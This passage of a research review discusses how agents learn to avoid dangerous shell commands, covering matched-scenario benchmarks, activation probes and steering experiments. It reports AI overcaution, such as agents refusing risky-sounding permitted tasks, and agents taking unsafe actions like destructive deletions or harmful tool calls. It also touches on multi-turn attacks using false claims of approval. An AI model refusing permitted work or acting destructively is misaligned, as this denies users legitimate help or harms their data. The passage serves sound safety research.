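We can also use the four cells to separate a mixture of these lessons if we measure each change in log-odds, as in the earlier two-parameter model. The change for the new command in harmless situations measures general timidity. Subtracting this baseline from the change for the trained command in harmless situations gives command avoidance, and subtracting it from the change for the new command in dangerous situations gives risk recognition.

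Suppose the agent ran each command 90% of the time in all situations before training. After training, it runs `rm -rf` in 10% of dangerous situations and 50% of harmless ones, and `find -delete` in 40% of dangerous situations and 85% of harmless ones. Timidity then accounts for a fall of about 0.5 in the log-odds of running `rm -rf` in dangerous situations, command avoidance for 1.7, and risk recognition for 2.1. These add up to 4.3, close to the observed fall of 4.4. A much larger observed fall would mean that the agent had learned to respond to danger mainly when using that command.

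### Benchmarks built on matched scenarios

Three benchmarks from 2026 match dangerous tasks with harmless ones that resemble them. In *AgentBoundary*, each family of tasks starts with an openly harmful one, and a language model writes three variants with the same topic, tools and workflow.

| Wording | Action permitted | Action forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary task | Harmful task in disguise |
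| Alarming | Permitted task that sounds risky | Openly harmful task |

The developers built 2,787 families of tasks and tested agents on 1,000 of them, a total of 4,000 tasks. Human reviewers confirmed the intended contrast between the disguised harmful task and the risky-sounding permitted one in 98.0% of families.

These are some of the results for 17 models and agent set-ups.

| Agent | Risky-sounding permitted tasks completed | Disguised harmful tasks handled safely |
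|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 have the same safety score, but Kimi K3 completes twice as many of the permitted tasks. The uncensored Qwen model completes 90.2% of these tasks, so the ordinary version's failures probably come from caution rather than inability. In 16 of the 17 set-ups, the most common failure within a matched pair is to handle the harmful task safely but not complete the permitted one.

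The scores are somewhat uncertain because language models rate each run from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and for safety. Human ratings were within one point of the models' ratings in 91.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 96.7% of safety comparisons. Since a rating of 2 counts as a pass, a one-point difference can change whether a run passes.

The developers also trained an add-on model that rewrites the agent's reasoning before it acts. Its training data included corrections to both needless refusals and unsafe plans. Across ten set-ups, the add-on raised completion of the risky-sounding tasks by an average of 18.2 points and safety on the disguised ones by 5.4. With GPT-5.5, an untrained add-on raised completion to 46.7% but lowered safety to 87.6%, while the trained one raised completion to 57.8% and kept safety at 99.5%. Over all four kinds of task, though, GPT-5.5's safety score fell from 99.4%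 to 95.5% with the trained add-on. These results suggest that training on both kinds of mistake can reduce over-refusal without much loss of safety, although the training changed only the add-on and not the agent itself.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests agents over longer interactions, averaging 14.7 turns. It has 22 kinds of attack and 35 scenarios, in many of which a simulated user adapts to the agent's replies. For example, the user might ask for a summary of a sales report, then for individual customers' records, and then claim that a manager has approved the request. Each safe twin is a matched scenario in which the policy permits the action, so a refusal that is correct in the adversarial scenario counts as over-refusal in its twin.

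GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar rates of unsafe completion (2% and 4%), but GPT-5.6 Sol completed 94% of permitted tasks and Opus only 72%. Of the 13 models, Mistral Large 3 had the highest rates of unsafe completion (58%) and over-refusal (33%). An agent that reacts to cues unrelated to danger could produce that pattern, but so could a weak agent. These averages don't show how often an agent handled both twins of a pair correctly, which would be better evidence of risk recognition.

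*AURA-Eval* suits branch pairs especially well. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut a recorded run just before a risky decision and ask a model for its next thought and action, so every model continues from the same prefix. They started from 157 runs in which the risk comes from ordinary use rather than an attack, and edited these into 1,249 test items. Many edits change a single source of risk, such as how many people the action affects, whether anyone can review it first, or whether it is reversible. In one case, the user wants a computer to shut down at midnight, and the edit replaces the video editor running on it with an intensive-care monitor.

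Other edits add or remove a safe way to fulfil the request, meaning an action that does what the user asked and avoids the risk. If the user only wants more disk space and there is a large cache folder, clearing the cache does both. If the user insists on deleting `old_backup` immediately and it holds the only copy of the data, no action does both, so the agent has to warn the user, ask or propose something else.

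All 20 models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe path. The rate rose from 5–7% to 27–40% for leading commercial models, and from 12–22% to 58–83% for general open-weight models. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because an agent that always did as it was told would be unsafe every time when there was no safe path, but only some of the time when there was one.

The type of response is better evidence of how well a model adapts. The leading commercial models rarely refused when a safe path existed. When there was no safe path, they most often proposed an alternative. Open-weight models more often went ahead with the request.

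When Shang and colleagues removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of previously safe cases became unsafe. This result calls for similar caution, because some cases would become unsafe even if the agent behaved identically in both versions. The same command is safer when someone has to approve it.

All three benchmarks vary whether the action is safe or permitted, and keep the task and tools as similar as possible. *AgentBoundary* also varies the wording. The experiments with unseen tools varied whether the agent had trained on the command, but none of the benchmarks does. A developer could test acceptable and unacceptable uses of both trained and untrained commands by training on branch pairs for only some of a benchmark's tools, then testing on matched scenarios for all of them.

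### Reading danger from inside a model

The difference between the two lessons might also be visible in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads a trajectory. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, looked for a danger signal there, using 180 matched pairs of recorded runs. The runs in each pair have identical messages and final actions, and differ only in the description of the tool that the agent called. In one pair, the agent logs in to a Twitter account with the user's name and password. The safe run's tool description explains both fields. In the unsafe run, the fields are called `u` and `p`, with no explanation, so it isn't clear which one takes the password.

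Jiao and Anderson averaged the difference between the activations for paired unsafe and safe runs to get a direction, $v$. For pairs left out of the average, they scored each run by how far its activations lay along $v$. In general-purpose language models, the unsafe run scored higher in up to 98% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

This direction might have detected only that some tool had a poor description. To test this, the same edit was made to a tool the agent never called, chosen for its similar description length and place in the list. This placebo changes the text in much the same way but does not affect the safety of the action. In Qwen3-4B, the direction scored the unsafe run above the original in 98.1% of pairs and above the placebo in 95.6%, but it scored the placebo above the original in only 54.4%. The model therefore represents whether the flaw affects the tool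 in use.

This signal still covers only a narrow kind of danger. It may reflect only a poor description of the called tool, and nobody reran the calls to see whether they went wrong. The direction for openly harmful content was almost perpendicular to this one, so these models don't seem to have a single signal for both kinds of danger.

Training a detector on more varied data did not fully solve this. Jiao and Anderson trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, on six safety benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B, it averaged an F1 score of 80.7 out of 100 on new runs from the same benchmarks, but only 62.6 when they left the tested benchmark out of training. A probe can also learn cues specific to its training data.

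Finding a reliable signal in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. In the same study, Jiao and Anderson examined guard models, which label an agent's runs as safe or unsafe. Activations inside the guards ranked up to 94% of the tool pairs correctly, yet the guards' verdicts on those pairs were no better than chance.

The formula for the branching step shows how this can happen. The model's preference for `ls` over `rm` was $(u_a - u_b) \cdot h(p)$, where $h(p)$ is its final representation of the prefix. Suppose danger shifts $h(p)$ by an amount $s$ along the direction $v$. The preference then changes by

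$$s\,(u_a - u_b) \cdot v$$

If $v$ is perpendicular to $u_a - u_b$, this is zero, even if a probe can easily read $s$. Jiao and Anderson measured the corresponding angle in the guards. The direction that separates the verdicts "unsafe" and "safe" was clearly aligned with the harmful-content direction, but barely more aligned with the tool-use direction than a random direction would be.

The angle at the final layer doesn't show whether the signal affects the choice, because a signal in an earlier layer can still act through later ones. The models in these experiments were also reading finished runs rather than choosing what to do. They had the signal without any branch-pair training, so finding it in a trained agent would not show that the agent had learned anything from the pairs.

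### Changing the signal and counting tool calls

A stronger test is to alter the signal and see whether the agent's choice changes. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models harmful requests with a web address and recorded whether the model called a tool to fetch the page. They compared these requests with versions in which a neutral phrase replaced the harmful operation, and computed the direction in the model's activations that separates the two. They then removed this direction while the model handled requests not used to estimate it.

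If the signal restrains the model, removing it should increase calls on harmful requests. Removing it raised these calls in four models, by 2.0 to 9.5 percentage points more than removing a random direction did. It had no clear effect on harmful requests in the other three, but in one of them, Mistral-7B, calls on the neutral versions rose by 4.8 points. The signal therefore has some influence in some models, and it isn't purely about harm.

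Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Tool Specifications Matter* by altering a different signal. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% as an agent. They traced most of the difference to the JSON format of the tool descriptions, which shifts the model's activations away from refusal. They computed the direction of this shift and subtracted it from the activations at several strengths.

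| Strength | Made a harmful call | Unusable output | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 45.0% | 7.5% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 77.5% | 20.0% |
| 12 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Strength 12 is the best setting if harmful calls are the only measure, but at that strength the model no longer produces any usable output. The result at strength 4 is also hard to interpret, because the test contained no harmless requests and the model may have become more likely to refuse those too.

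Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, studied agents that type shell commands, as in the disk-space example. They trained a probe to detect harmful steps, and included harmless steps that look like harmful commands so that the probe couldn't rely on syntax alone. When the probe detected a harmful step, they shifted the activations it relied on most. This greatly reduced harmful actions in three small models but also made more outputs get stuck in a loop or break off. A language model chose the strength of each shift by comparing the resulting actions, so some of the improvement may come from that selection.

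In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction from the model's own behaviour, giving more weight to prompts that more often led to unsafe calls. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction estimated from five languages reduced unsafe calls by 22 percentage points on prompts in Arabic, which was not one of the five. The direction is therefore unlikely to depend on particular words. They measured ordinary tool use separately, though only in English.

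Such controls matter because a change that reduces unsafe calls may reduce all calls. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a single direction that raises or lowers a model's overall rate of tool calls. It also works for six tools that the researchers left out when estimating it. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports a similar direction that carries over to other tools and subject areas. Shifting a model along such a direction to lower its call rate would look like a general reluctance to call tools, not a response to risk. An experiment on a danger signal should therefore include a call-rate direction as a control, alongside a random direction.

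Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, used risky and harmless versions of 192 tasks, each paused just before an action. They continued every task once with a neutral reminder and once with a reminder to consider safety. They then copied a late layer's activations from the safety run into the neutral run. In most of the eight agents, this made the next tool call match the safety run more often than copying a middle layer's activations or adding random noise did.

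By a late layer, however, the model may already have chosen an action, in which case the copied activations transfer that choice rather than a judgement about danger. Copying activations between the risky and harmless versions of a task, with the same reminder in both, would test the response to danger more directly.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests an agent before and after training on branch pairs, and it seems no other published study does. The closest is a small experiment by Nawal and colleagues, who fine-tuned their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with normal answers. The training data contained no tool calls, so the fine-tuning did not cover fetching a page.

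In three of the models, calls on harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still fetched the page for 95% to 99% of harmless requests. This matches the result expected for a new command in the four-cell table if the models recognise risk. But the harmless requests only asked for a summary of the page, so the models could have told them apart from the harmful ones by wording alone. In the other four models, training reduced calls on harmless requests or disrupted tool use altogether. Each result also comes from a single run of supervised fine-tuning, which used no rejected actions.

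The missing experiment would train three versions of the same model. One would learn from branch pairs in dangerous situations only, and another from the same pairs plus reversed pairs. The third would use SFT on the safe actions alone, to show what the rejected actions add. The training pairs would include some destructive commands and leave out others with the same effects. The tests would use both sets of commands in matched dangerous and harmless situations.

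Some test situations should also be dangerous for a reason the training pairs never varied, so the agent can't pass by checking for one familiar detail.

Much of this testing could use the AURA-Eval format, in which the model reads a fixed prefix and chooses the next action. Differences in earlier steps then wouldn't affect the comparison, but the developer would still need complete runs to see whether the agent finishes its work. The developer should also train each version with several random seeds and use separate tasks to choose checkpoints.

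The test would need to be fairly large. In the earlier example, the estimate of 1.7 for command avoidance would have a standard error of about 0.8 with 50 independent situations in each cell and about 0.4 with 200. SafeBranch had 32 held-out tasks in total.

Researchers could also test the same models internally. They would use matched situations to estimate a direction in the model's activations that represents danger, then remove it and measure how much more often the agent deletes `old_backup`. If branch pairs teach risk recognition, removing the direction should increase deletions more after training than before. If they teach command avoidance, the trained agent should still avoid `rm -rf` when the direction is removed. Training may change how the model represents danger, so researchers would need to estimate the direction separately before and after training.
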